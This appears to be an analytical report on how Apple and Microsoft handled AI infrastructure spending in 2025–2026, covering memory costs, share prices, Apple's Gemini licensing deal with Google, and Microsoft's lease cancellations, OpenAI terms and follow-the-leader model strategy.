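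A late entrant such as Apple is in more danger if customers stop turning to their phones first. On the July call, an analyst asked Ternus about AI devices that OpenAI and SpaceX might be preparing, and he answered only that Apple saw plenty of opportunity. AI agents that book travel and buy goods for users might also reduce the use of apps and web searches, which earn Apple money. When an analyst asked in October 2025 whether AI was already slowing searches, Cook said that Apple's combined revenue from its own and other companies' advertising had set a record, but he declined to split the figure. Services revenue grew 9.8% in the September quarter of 2026, the slowest rate in three years, but this is weak evidence of an effect from AI because exchange rates explain some of the slowdown.

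Ioannou concedes that the strategy could fail if some developers build a lasting lead, because Apple would then depend on suppliers that control the most important technology of the period. The evidence from open-weight models on whether this will happen is mixed. Some are close substitutes for the newest models, but many customers still pay much more for the newest ones.

He also argues that Apple's wealth would let it buy talent and start-ups cheaply if the boom ended. By December 2026, the boom had not ended and Apple had not used this option. Apple is also returning to shareholders much of the money it would need. Its cash and securities exceed its debts by about $57 billion, a little more than half of what it returned to them in a single year.

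### The bill for other companies' data centres

The AI boom has raised Apple's costs anyway, because data centres need enormous numbers of memory chips, which phones and laptops also use. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of the world's DRAM, the main type of working memory. As they sold more to data centres, other buyers faced shortages and much higher prices.

Memory prices turned against Apple suddenly. In October 2025 Parekh told analysts that they were slightly in Apple's favour and that there was "nothing really to note". By June 2026 Apple was raising the prices of Macs and iPads. Cook explained a month later that the company was in "a 100-year flood on the memory pricing". In November Ternus said that memory would cost even more in the December quarter and that he expected prices to keep rising after that. According to Snell, Apple had by then raised prices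 across its products, which makes it hard to tell how much of its revenue growth came from selling more devices.

Apple's gross margin shows that higher prices did not cover the whole increase in costs. Part of the margin's earlier improvement came from refunds of American import tariffs, so the table shows the margin with and without the refunds. The forecast for the December quarter includes no refunds.

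| Quarter | Gross margin | Without tariff refunds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July to September 2025 | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| April to June 2026 | about 50% | about 48% |
| July to September 2026 | 47.9% | about 47% |
| October to December 2026 (forecast) | 45% to 46% | 45% to 46% |

Apple's margin would fall 2.5 percentage points from 48% to the middle of the forecast. On a year's revenue of $479 billion, that would cost Apple $12 billion, a third more than its capital expenditure. Memory prices, which Snell blames for the forecast, aren't the only cause. Evans also mentions the cost of introducing Siri AI, and Parekh said that cloud bills and the revenue Apple sets aside would both affect the margin.

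Shortages also reduced Apple's sales. It could not make enough Macs and iPads to meet demand, which contributed to a 10% fall in iPad revenue in the September quarter. Apple also had trouble getting enough advanced processors, though that problem had started to ease by November.

Apple has made larger purchase commitments to secure parts. Ternus said that its purchase obligations for manufacturing had grown by $33 billion in one quarter, which is more than three and a half years of capital expenditure at the 2026 rate. Snell attributes the increase to memory prices. Apple's inventory of parts and finished goods also rose, from $5.7 billion to $14.5 billion in a year, which Evans attributes to preparations for new products. The larger inventory tied up $8.8 billion of cash, almost as much as Apple spent on buildings and equipment.

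Building data centres would not have spared Apple these costs, because it would have needed memory for its servers as well as its phones and paid the same high prices for both. Its low spending does leave it exposed to a memory market driven by other companies' spending, and it can do little except raise its prices, accept lower margins or find another supplier. Cook said in July that Apple was "evaluating all options".

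### How the shares moved in 2026

By 30 July 2026 Apple's shares had risen 23% for the year, to $333.85. On 2 November they closed at $338.32, up about 25% for the year. In early December MacDailyNews put the company's market value at $5.04 trillion, which implies a share price of roughly $347, a rise of about 28%. The S&P 500 had risen about 13% by late October.

The heavy spenders' shares often fell on news of more spending. Alphabet's fell 7% in one day in July, after the company raised its 2026 spending forecast above $200 billion and reported negative free cash flow. Meta's fell by a similar amount the following week. But Meta's shares had risen nearly 9% at the start of July on the report that it might sell computing to other companies. Investors seem to worry less about how much the companies spend than about who will pay for it.

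Analysts credited Apple's caution for its gains. Thomas Monteiro of Investing.com called Apple "the safe haven in the storm" as investors grew anxious about cash flow at other large technology companies (Ortutay, 2026, *Tim Cook’s last quarter as Apple CEO*). Jacob Bourne of the research firm Emarketer gave Wheatley a similar explanation for the high price of Apple's shares.

Growth in Apple's earnings explains most of the rise in its share price without any such premium. Earnings per share grew 20% in the 2026 financial year, to $8.98. About two percentage points of that growth came from buybacks, which spread the profit over fewer shares. The shares cost about 36 times the previous financial year's earnings at the start of 2026 and about 38 times in early November, so investors were paying about 4% more for each dollar of profit.

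Apple's shares may still trade at a premium. Wheatley reports that Martin Yang, an analyst at the investment bank Oppenheimer, expected Apple's earnings to grow by only about 1% in the coming year. Shares usually become cheaper relative to profits when growth is about to slow, but Apple's did not. Investors may have been paying for safety, or expecting memory prices to fall and growth to return.

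Investors do not always reward low capital spending. IBM spent an even smaller share of its revenue on buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026 than Apple did over its financial year, yet IBM's shares were down about 14% to 15% for the year by late October. IBM's customers had moved money from its software to AI hardware, while Apple's customers kept buying phones. Apple's shares fell as much as 8% after the July results, in the same week as Meta's, because the company forecast slower growth and shortages of parts.

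One year of share prices is also weak evidence of whether the data centres will pay off, since most have yet to open or have only just begun to earn revenue. If the boom ended, memory would probably become cheaper and Apple's margins would recover, while the heavy spenders would be left with capacity they could not fill. But Apple's shares trade at about 36 times the coming year's expected earnings, so they could also fall a long way in a general market decline.

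## Apple and Google: licensing a frontier model instead of training one

On 12 January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple would base its models on Google's Gemini models. Apple had been training its own models but still could not deliver the improved Siri it had advertised in 2024. The deal gave Apple access to frontier technology without the spending that usually goes with it. It also tied Siri to Google, whose Android system is the iPhone's main competitor.

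### What the companies confirmed and what the press reported

In their joint statement (Google, 2026), Apple and Google described a "multi-year collaboration". The next generation of Apple Foundation Models, the models behind Apple's AI features, would build on Gemini and Google's cloud technology, and would help run a more personal Siri later that year. Apple said it had compared the options and found Google's technology "the most capable foundation". The AI features would still run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's own servers.

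The companies gave no price, end date or model size. The usual figures, about $1 billion a year for a model with 1.2 trillion parameters, come from Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year for Siri* (2025), which was published two months earlier and relied on unnamed sources. The companies were still finalising the agreement then, so the terms may have changed.

*Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* cites a Financial Times report that the deal is formally a cloud computing contract, not a licence. It also cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that Apple can fine-tune the models (train them further for its own purposes) and controls the apps in which people use them. Kahn and Nolan (2026), in *Google wins big in AI deal with Apple*, add that the partnership is not exclusive. Neither company has confirmed any of this.

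At Apple's yearly developer conference in June, its software chief, Craig Federighi, said, "We use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers," according to Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, in a piece republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), writes that Apple made its new models by distillation, training them partly on Gemini's output, and did some of the training on Google's TPU chips. So Apple seems to be paying Google for help in building its own models as well as for computing.

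### From the phone to Google's data centres

At one byte per parameter, a model with 1.2 trillion parameters fills 1,200 gigabytes of memory. A phone with 12 gigabytes could hold a hundredth of it. Siri AI therefore uses models of different sizes in three places.

A small model on the phone handles the simplest requests, such as Olson's example of asking for a recipe. The phone can send harder requests to a larger model on Private Cloud Compute. The most demanding requests go to Apple's top model, AFM Cloud Pro, which runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Olson expects that a request to find the three riskiest clauses in a 40-page contract would probably go there.

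| Where the model runs | Who owns the machine | What a request costs Apple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| iPhone, iPad or Mac | The customer | Nothing |
| Private Cloud Compute | Apple | Electricity and upkeep, plus wear on servers that Apple has bought |
| Google's data centres | Google | A cloud bill |

The January statement mentioned only the first two places, although Bloomberg had reported that a later, more capable model might run on Google's servers. Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, reports that those servers use Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chips and that the model has 1.2 trillion parameters. Earlier reports gave that figure for a version adapted for Apple's own servers, so nobody outside the companies can be sure how large the model in Google's data centres is.

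Apple says that Google's servers store none of the data and that Google cannot use it for training. Federighi went further, saying users' requests are "never accessible to anyone". Olson complains that Apple's executives did not explain how this works. Her complaint matters because encryption alone can't keep that promise. The chip has to process each request in readable form, so the user's privacy depends on whether the server keeps its operators from seeing the request and deletes it after answering. Apple can design its own servers to do both, but in Google's data centres it has to rely partly on other companies' hardware, so checks by outside researchers would be more useful there.

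Google may still have been the safest of the available partners. Hamza Mudassir, who teaches strategy at Cambridge and runs a start-up, suggested to Kahn and Nolan that Google could give stronger guarantees about data because it owns its cloud. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing, so any guarantee they gave would also depend on the companies they rent from.

Apple has not published how many Siri AI requests are handled on devices, in Private Cloud Compute and in outside clouds. Its managers declined to give the split on the November earnings call, according to the newsletter article *What Does Apple Do?* (Sean, 2026). That split largely determines what Siri will cost Apple as more people use it.

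### The fee beside the cost of training

The reported annual fee is about 0.2% of Apple's $479 billion revenue and less than three days of its free cash flow. Matsuoka estimates that one frontier training run in 2026 costs about $1.5 billion, excluding staff, failed runs and the machines needed to serve users. That equals eighteen months of the fee. If all research computing costs ten times as much as the final run, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, each new model would cost about $15 billion, or fifteen years of the fee.

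Apple could have afforded even that amount, which is 11% of one year's free cash flow and much less than it spends on buying back its own shares. So the low price cannot be the whole reason for the deal. A company that spends $15 billion on training may end up with a model that is worse than Gemini, and it has to sell phones without a good assistant in the meantime. The licence gave Apple a model of known quality sooner.

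Apple could also have adapted an open-weight model, which Matsuoka estimates would have cost only tens of millions of dollars, far less than $1 billion a year. Apple was presumably paying for a model nearer the frontier, and perhaps for a partner that could also provide large-scale computing.

Google had already trained Gemini for its own products, so adapting it for Apple added little to its costs. Any fee above that small extra cost and below the price of Apple's next best option would benefit both companies. The reported $1 billion looks closer to Google's extra cost than to the price of Apple's alternative. Apple had also been evaluating models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* attributes the price to Apple's skill in playing the three companies against one another. But Google may also be earning part of its return through access to iPhone users.

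It is also unclear whether the fee includes the computing needed to answer requests. At the two cents per answer used in earlier examples, $1 billion pays for 50 billion answers a year. Kahn and Nolan put the number of iPhone users at about 1.5 billion, so each user would get one answer every eleven days. Google's cost per answer may well be lower, but a flat $1 billion still could not cover heavy use of a large model by most iPhone owners. Either the phone and Apple's servers handle most requests, or Apple will pay Google much more than the reported fee.

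### Where the bills appear

Neither a model licence nor a cloud bill adds to Apple's capital expenditure. The cloud bill for Siri AI instead goes into the cost of Services, which includes iCloud, advertising and the App Store. In the quarter to September, Services brought in $31.6 billion and cost $7.6 billion, for a gross margin of 76.0%. An extra $1 billion a year would reduce that margin by about 0.8 percentage points, and $4 billion would reduce it by more than three points. The margin was slightly higher than June's 75.6%, but Siri AI was available for only part of the September quarter, so its cost would not yet have shown.

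Apple counts the cost of the computing it uses to develop its AI as research and development spending. In its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to June, Apple attributed the rise in that spending mainly to infrastructure costs, including AI, and to staff.

Suppose a company signs a five-year licence, at $1 billion a year, for software that it can run on its own machines. Leaving interest aside, it records a $5 billion asset and a $5 billion liability on the first day. Each year it then pays $1 billion of the liability and charges $1 billion of the asset against profit. If it instead buys the same software as a service that runs on the supplier's machines, it records nothing at the start and a $1 billion cost each year. Profit is the same in both cases, and neither involves capital expenditure.

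American accounting rules generally allow the first treatment only if the customer has the right to take the software and could feasibly run it itself. The version of the model adapted for Apple's own servers might qualify, but one that runs only in Google's data centres probably would not.

Apple's annual report of November 2026 shows large increases in licences and purchase commitments. The figures below come from Cape Fear Advisors' (2026) reading of the report in *Apple, Adding It Up*, a newsletter that analyses company filings. The first two rows are spending over a year, and the last two are year-end balances.

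| $ billion | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital expenditure | 12.7 | 9.0 | −3.7 |
| Research and development | 34.6 | 45.8 | +11.2 |
| Licensed intangible assets | 16.1 | 29.6 | +13.5 |
| Purchase commitments | 13.3 | 24.8 | +11.5 |

Adding these rows together doesn't give the cost of Apple's AI, because the research budget also pays for new devices and the commitments include content and distribution rights. Apple doesn't publish a breakdown. A licence can also start as a commitment and become an asset when its term begins, so adding the two could count it twice.

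The commitments run mostly to 2030, with $5.5 billion to $6.7 billion due each year, so the reported Google fee would be less than a fifth of each year's payments. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Apple's commitments jumped by $19.9 billion in the quarter before the Google announcement, and that new licences appeared in the quarter after it. The newsletter does not claim that one event caused another. Five years of the reported fee would come to only $5 billion, a quarter of the jump. Spread over four or five years, the new licences cost about $3 billion a year, three times the fee. Either the Google deal is much bigger than Bloomberg reported, or most of these sums pay for other things. Cape Fear Advisors thinks both may be partly true.

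The accounts do not fully support the title of the newsletter's summary, which places Apple's AI bills in "rent and licenses", because they do not show how much of the commitment is for computing. But Apple is clearly using machines in Google's data centres that it would otherwise have had to buy. At Epoch AI's rate of 24 cents of yearly cost per dollar of servers, $1 billion a year rents about $4.2 billion of equipment. If half of the reported fee pays for computing, the deal spared Apple about $2.1 billion of capital expenditure, nearly a quarter of its 2026 total.

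Adding all $13.5 billion of new licences to Apple's capital expenditure gives $22.5 billion, or 4.7% of revenue, still far below the roughly 40% at Alphabet in its latest quarter. Alphabet's commitments of $1.08 trillion are more than forty times the $24.8 billion in the table for Apple, although Apple has also promised to buy $89.7 billion of components and manufacturing.

If Siri AI becomes popular, Apple will need more computing than it has committed to buy, and will have to pay whatever the price is then. Apple warned investors in its June report that it relies on outside cloud providers, that capacity is scarce and getting more expensive, and that it may not be able to get enough on reasonable terms. It said a shortage could delay new features or limit existing ones. By renting, Apple has avoided the risk of owning idle data centres, but it is more exposed to shortages than a company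 that built its own.

### What Google could ask for in return

Olson (2026) argues in *Apple Is Handing a Lot of Power to Its Huge Rival* that the deal gives Google leverage over Apple. Once Apple has built its AI around Alphabet's technology, replacing it would be expensive and disruptive. Google could use that to demand better terms elsewhere, above all in search. Google pays Apple to be the default search engine on iPhones, and in 2022 the payment was $20 billion, according to court documents, or twenty times the reported Gemini fee. A 5% cut to the search payment would cost Apple as much as a doubling of the Gemini fee.

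The cost to Apple of switching suppliers limits how much Google can demand. Suppose switching would cost Apple $500 million in engineering and $2 billion in lost profit while Siri was worse. Google could then extract up to $2.5 billion through higher fees or lower search payments before Apple would be better off leaving. The replies to Olson mostly give reasons to think the real switching cost is small.

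Apple has other possible suppliers. Its deal with Google is not exclusive, and it kept the option of passing Siri questions to ChatGPT. Open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones, and Apple could run one on its own servers. But Apple has fewer options than this suggests. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had made a "conscious decision" not to supply Apple's models because it is developing its own devices, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called Apple the company's main long-term rival. Anthropic was already paying high prices for scarce computing in 2026. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and Apple might find it politically hard to put one inside Siri in the United States.

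Apple also keeps its own models and interface. Customers talk to Siri and may never notice a change in the model behind it. Apple can presumably move AFM Cloud Pro to another cloud more easily because it runs on Nvidia chips, which other clouds also rent out, rather than on TPUs. But Apple distilled its models from Gemini, and the companies have not disclosed whether it can keep using and improving them after the agreement ends. If it can, a break with Google would leave Siri working but gradually falling behind. Otherwise, Apple would have to replace the models at once, and Olson would be right about the cost.

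Google would also lose out if the deal ended. Kahn and Nolan think the bigger prize for Google is access to iPhone users. It might get a share of the revenue when people find and buy products through Siri, and perhaps one day have its Gemini app preinstalled on iPhones. Google also has a defensive reason to stay, because people may ask Siri questions they would once have typed into a search box, and Google would much rather supply the answers than see OpenAI do it. Olson adds that courts and regulators are already examining the ties between the two companies. She counts this as a risk for Apple, since a court might unwind parts of the relationship, but it would also make it dangerous for Google to link the price of Gemini openly to the search deal.

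Apple has relied on partners before, with two different outcomes. It never built a search engine, and Kahn and Nolan note that relying on Google's has not hurt its growth. With chips, it learned from its suppliers and then designed its own. Mudassir thinks the Gemini deal gives Apple time to make strong models small enough to run on a phone, which would be closer to what it did with chips. Apple would have to keep funding its own research while licensing Google's model, and it appears to be doing so, since its research budget is rising.

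Apple may have to prepare for a change of supplier anyway because of China. Siri AI's first release left out China and the European Union for regulatory reasons. Greater China brought in 18% of Apple's sales in the nine months to June, and Google offers few of its services on the mainland, so Apple will probably have to make Siri work there with another company's model. If it succeeds, it will have a much better idea of what replacing Google elsewhere would cost.

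## Microsoft: holding back in 2025, then spending again

Unlike Apple, Microsoft is a hyperscaler, and it was on course to become the largest when it began giving up data-centre sites. It had invested in OpenAI in 2019, and by 2023 it was securing buildings and power for AI faster than its rivals. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, had expected it to overtake Amazon in 2026 or 2027. In November 2025 he asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about the pullback on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. By then Microsoft was already spending heavily again.

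### The leases that Microsoft dropped

On 21 February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen, who question data-centre developers about their customers, wrote that Microsoft had cancelled American leases for a couple of hundred megawatts with at least two private operators. Gizmodo's *Analysts Notice Microsoft Quietly Cancelling Data Center Leases* adds that Microsoft was also turning fewer of its preliminary agreements into leases, and that the analysts thought it had too much capacity. *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025) reports that the analysts also saw Microsoft moving some of its planned international spending to the United States.

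A second note, on 26 March, raised the total to two gigawatts of cancelled and postponed projects in the United States and Europe, according to DCD's *Microsoft cancels up to 2GW of data center projects, says TD Cowen*. Google and Meta took over some of the capacity. Microsoft replied that it might "strategically pace or adjust" its building in some areas, but that it was on track to spend the planned $80 billion on AI infrastructure that financial year (Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*).

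The two gigawatts in the headlines covered only non-binding letters of intent, according to Dylan Patel, Ontiveros and Barkin (2025) in *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze*. Such letters record that two companies expect to sign a contract but don't oblige them to. Microsoft still had about five gigawatts under binding leases that would start between 2025 and 2028. But Patel, Ontiveros and Barkin also say that over two quarters the company had walked away from significantly more than two gigawatts of non-binding deals.

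Dropping a lease also saves the cost of the machines, since the tenant usually supplies them. Epoch AI's earlier estimate put computing hardware at $30 billion per gigawatt, so two gigawatts would eventually have needed about $60 billion of it. By November 2025 Dylan Patel expected Microsoft to have about 9.5 gigawatts in 2028, roughly a quarter less than the 12 to 13 he had forecast before the pause. Microsoft was still growing, but more slowly than he had forecast.

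### Nadella's reasons

In the same month as TD Cowen's first note, Nadella told Dwarkesh Patel in *Satya Nadella* that "there will be overbuild", because companies and governments had all heard that they needed more computing and would race to build it. He was "thrilled" to be leasing a lot of capacity in 2027 and 2028, because so much building would lower prices. Krishna also expected a glut when he spoke of buying assets at 30 cents on the dollar.

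Patel asked why, if AI could make the world economy grow by 10% a year, Microsoft was spending $80 billion and not $800 billion. Nadella answered that supply and demand need not match every year but have to meet at some point. He wanted earlier investment to produce sales before he invested much more, so he watched Microsoft's revenue from inference.

In the November interview, Nadella gave reasons that don't depend on a glut. One was how quickly Nvidia now replaces its chips. Each new generation packs more power into a rack and needs different cooling, so a building designed for one may not suit the next. He did not want to be left with "four or five years of depreciation on one generation". He would rather spread 3.5 gigawatts over 2027 and 2028 than build it all in 2027.

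Location also mattered. European rules can stop a company from sending customers' data to Texas for processing, and people who use AI interactively need a data centre fairly close by. Nadella also wanted a fleet that could switch between training, inference and ordinary cloud work, and between different developers' models. A data centre built around one model could lose much of its value if a rival found a better model design.

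By November 2025 demand was clearly strong, so Nadella had reason to describe the pause as a change of mix rather than a misjudgement. His February remarks are better evidence of what he believed when Microsoft was dropping the leases, and they show he expected computing to get cheaper.

### What a year's delay can be worth

A company can sensibly put off an investment even if it expects to make it eventually. Suppose it can buy chips for $50 billion that will be worth $70 billion if demand comes, which is 60% likely, and $20 billion if it doesn't. Buying now earns $20 billion if demand comes and loses $30 billion if it doesn't, so the expected profit is zero.

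The company could instead wait a year and buy only if demand comes. Being late would cost it $5 billion in lost business, reducing its gain in the good case to $15 billion. That gain also arrives a year later, so discounting it at 10% brings it down to $13.6 billion. In the bad case the company buys nothing, so it loses nothing. With a 60% chance of the good case, waiting is worth 60% of $13.6 billion, or about $8 billion.

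| $ billion | Buy now | Wait a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If demand comes | 20 | 13.6 |
| If it doesn't | −30 | 0 |
| Average at 60% odds | 0 | 8.2 |
| Average at 90% odds | 15 | 12.3 |

If p is the probability of demand, buying now is worth 50p − 30 and waiting is worth 13.6p, both in billions of dollars. Buying now is worth more only when p is above about 82%. Below that, avoiding the $30 billion loss matters more than being late. At 90%, buying now is worth nearly $3 billion more than waiting.

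Microsoft and Alphabet could agree about every cost and still choose differently because one was more confident about demand. The choice also depends on the cost of delay. At 60% odds of strong demand, waiting is worthwhile unless being late would cost $20 billion or more, while at 90% odds a cost of $2 billion is enough to favour buying now.

The example assumes that chips still cost $50 billion a year later. If a new generation supplied the same computing for $45 billion, waiting would be worth $10.9 billion. If a shortage pushed the price up to $65 billion, waiting would be worth nothing, because the company would gain nothing by buying even if demand came. Nadella's February argument relied on prices falling. The example also assumes that the company can still find a site and chips when it decides to buy, but Google and Meta had taken some of the sites that Microsoft gave up.

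### The new terms with OpenAI

OpenAI would have accounted for much of the demand that Microsoft doubted, so the odds of that demand appearing depended largely on OpenAI's ability and willingness to keep paying. Nadella said in November 2025 that he had not wanted Microsoft to be "a hoster for one company", and that he expected any company with large enough needs to run its own data centres eventually.

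The two companies changed their agreement that autumn. Microsoft told investors in October that OpenAI had contracted for another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. According to Dylan Patel, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, the right to be first to offer OpenAI new capacity. Nadella said in November that OpenAI could run ChatGPT on any cloud, but that its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, had to stay on Azure, with a few exceptions such as for the American government.

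Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's models until 2032. It can also use OpenAI's designs for chips and computer systems, and Nadella said consumer devices were the only exception. Microsoft can therefore sell products based on frontier models without training its own, which makes its position much safer than an ordinary customer's.

Other cloud companies took the business that Microsoft declined. Dylan Patel expected Oracle, which then had a fifth of Microsoft's computing capacity, to overtake it by the end of 2027 while earning a gross margin of 35%. Epoch AI puts the cost of running and replacing a gigawatt of capacity at $8.5 billion a year, so the 3.5 gigawatts that Patel thought Microsoft had forgone would cost about $30 billion a year. At a 35% margin, that capacity would bring in $46 billion a year and leave a gross profit of $16 billion. By this crude estimate, the forgone profit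 is about a tenth of the $155 billion of operating income that Microsoft earned in the year to June 2026.

Nadella told analysts in October 2025 that he wanted customers who also buy storage and ordinary computing, and that he always felt better the day after turning down concentrated business (CRN Asia, *Microsoft Q1 earnings*). A customer that rents only AI chips can switch providers more easily, and Microsoft earns much of its margin on the services around the chips.

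Even so, OpenAI still accounts for a large part of Microsoft's future sales. Microsoft's backlog grew 84% in the year to June 2026, to $678 billion, but only 25% without OpenAI, according to Microsoft (2026). The backlog was about $368 billion a year earlier. Even if none of that was OpenAI's, 25% growth would bring other customers' total to only $461 billion, so OpenAI's share of the new backlog was at least $217 billion, or nearly a third. OpenAI matters less to current sales, since customers other than frontier developers brought in nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue that year.

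### Spending again

Microsoft's capital expenditure was rising quickly again within months of the cancelled leases. In October 2025 it said it would increase its AI capacity by more than 80% that financial year and double its data-centre footprint over two years. It spent more than $145 billion in the year to June 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*. It opened 88 data centres and added about a gigawatt of capacity in the final three months of that year.

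Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for the 2026 calendar year twice, but neither change meant that it was pulling back on spending again. Quartz (2026) reports that the forecast first fell in July, from about $190 billion to $175 billion, because Microsoft began assuming that its data centres and offices last 25 years instead of 15.

That assumption affects how Microsoft records its leases. American accounting rules treat a lease much like a purchase, as a "finance lease", if it meets any of several tests. One test is whether the lease covers most of the asset's life, which companies often take to mean at least 75%. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life, so the longer life turns more leases into operating leases. Microsoft counts finance leases in its capital expenditure but not operating leases, though it pays the same rent either way. Microsoft's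 finance chief, Amy Hood, said the investment plan was otherwise unchanged.

The second cut, to about $170 billion in October, came because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity that Microsoft had agreed to rent. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter to September and expected to spend more than $50 billion in the next, according to its *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Hood expected spending to speed up again in the first half of 2027.

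Microsoft remained in a much better cash position than the other heavy spenders. In the quarter to September, its operations brought in $58.0 billion and it spent $39.4 billion on property and equipment, leaving $18.6 billion of free cash flow. That spending equalled 68% of its operating cash flow, compared with 121% at Alphabet and 106% at Meta.

Microsoft's free cash flow stayed positive mainly because its business turned 63% of its revenue into cash, helped by strong billing and collections, while Alphabet had $17.4 billion tied up in items such as unpaid bills. Caution about spending played a smaller part, since the $39.4 billion Microsoft spent was 43% of its revenue of $92.3 billion, slightly above Alphabet's 40%. Microsoft also expected positive free cash flow for the whole financial year to June 2027, though Hood said it might raise money from investors if the terms were attractive.

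In June 2026, when asked whether Microsoft had underinvested, Nadella answered "Not really", according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*. He had divided Microsoft's computing capacity between Azure customers, its own products and research, and was not trying to match rivals quarter by quarter. Azure's revenue grew 48% in the quarter to September, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, faster than AWS at 39% but far slower than Google Cloud at 103%. Azure would probably have grown faster with more capacity to sell.

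### Renting during a shortage

By November 2025 Microsoft had announced deals to rent capacity from the neoclouds Iris Energy, Nebius and Lambda, and it was also buying capacity from Oracle. When Dylan Patel asked how this fitted with the pause, Nadella said that Microsoft could now see the demand and was happy to serve it wherever other companies had built. He said it would lease finished buildings, have buildings made to order, or rent chips as a service.

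Rental prices rose in 2026, contrary to his prediction. Krishna said in June that the hourly price of AI chips had doubled in six months, and Oracle was renewing or reselling capacity at a 20% premium. In the earlier example of $10 billion of chips, a company that rented them for $2.4 billion a year made $0.6 billion in profit. A 20% higher rent would cut that profit to $0.1 billion, and a doubled rent would turn it into a loss of $1.8 billion. A company that had bought the chips would still earn $1 billion a year.

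A company that put off building in early 2025 because it expected cheaper rents in 2026 would have paid more. But the increases do not show that Nadella was wrong about 2027 and 2028, because those years had not begun and many of the data centres that companies ordered during the boom had not opened.

The shortage of computing capacity may have hurt Microsoft more than the price of it did. In January 2026 Azure's growth fell just short of expectations because Microsoft had kept more computing for its own research and products. By June it was refusing to rent bare chips to many new AI developers, known as neolabs. "I wish I could add more Neolabs on Azure, we just cannot," Nadella told Stratechery. He called such sales easy money and preferred to keep capacity for companies that had bought from Microsoft for years. The shortage forced him to choose between customers, although he might have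 turned some neolabs away even without it.

In October, Hood said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply," as quoted by Herrera (2026) in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*. Microsoft had arranged to rent chips as a service from the late suppliers, and some of these contracts slipped into 2027. By renting, Microsoft avoided building the capacity itself but became dependent on other companies' building schedules.

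Microsoft partly made up for the delays by getting more out of the machines it already had. It increased the work its systems could do for its Copilot assistant by more than 50% in one quarter and found underused processors to rent out. Azure beat expectations as a result. Hood warned that such gains are hard to predict, and Microsoft was counting on more of them to meet its next forecast.

Anthropic's accounts show how a shortage can hurt a company that rents computing capacity for short periods. It made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 but lost $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on its short-term computing contracts. It spent $5 billion on them. If that was even 13% more than long-term capacity would have cost, the difference was about $575 million, enough to account for the whole loss.

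The contracts were not the only cause of the loss, since Anthropic would have made an operating profit without its $2 billion charge for employees' donations. The extra chips presumably brought in revenue that it would otherwise have lost, so expensive computing may still have been better than none. Although the loss is good evidence that short contracts were costly, it is weak evidence that Anthropic was wrong to sign them.

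Anthropic has since made a longer commitment. According to Herrera, it must spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Spread evenly, that is about $6.8 billion a year. Microsoft gets steady income from a developer that competes with OpenAI, while Anthropic gets capacity it can plan around but must keep paying for even if demand falls.

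### Staying behind the frontier on purpose

Microsoft was more consistent about models than about data centres. In April 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, said its strategy was "to really play a very tight second", because frontier models take so much capital. Microsoft would build models three to six months behind the best. This is cheaper, because other developers have by then shown what works, and it would let Microsoft concentrate on particular uses. In a CNBC interview republished by NBC San Diego, he also called it "absolutely mission-critical" that Microsoft could eventually do without outside developers.

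Microsoft's plan to follow the leading AI developers depended on access to their models. It could sell OpenAI's newest models while its own lagged, so its customers never had to use something six months old. Nadella said in November 2025 that, with access to OpenAI's GPT models, the last thing he wanted was to use computing power to duplicate them. Microsoft trained the first text model in its in-house MAI family on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The model entered a public ranking based on users' votes at around 13th place and had fallen to 36th by November. The new agreement with OpenAI let Microsoft say openly that it would build a leading research team of its own.

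Nadella gave a second argument for following, which he called a "winner's curse". A developer may do all the hard work on a model that is "one copy away" from becoming a commodity, while the company with the customers' data and the surrounding software earns the profit. Dylan Patel answered that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from well below 40% to above 60% during 2025, even as more open-weight models appeared.

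He also pointed to GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers, which by his estimate had fallen from most of the market for AI coding tools to less than a quarter in a year. Anthropic's Claude Code and the start-up Cursor, both from companies that hardly existed five years earlier, had each reached about the same revenue as Copilot. Nadella replied that the market had grown enormously and that the new tools still stored much of their code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Microsoft was selling more than before, despite its smaller share.

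Suleyman still believed in the plan a year later. "There's actually an enormous advantage in being just behind the frontier," he told Albergotti (2026) in *Microsoft doesn’t mind following the leader on AI*. In June 2026 Microsoft released seven MAI models, which he said matched the best models of a few months earlier (Semafor, *Microsoft’s AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played*). Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft had built them from scratch without learning from another developer's model, although some later improvements drew on OpenAI's technology. Because Microsoft owns the models, it can license them to companies that want to train them further on their own data.

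By October Microsoft had made the plan a formal goal of matching leading models within three to six months of their release, at a fraction of the training cost. The goal is not ambitious in itself, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a similar time on general tests and Microsoft could have downloaded one. It gains more from models it can fit to its own chips and products. Its MAI-Cyber model, for example, handled more than 40% of the scans in one of its security tools, at an 18% lower cost per scan.

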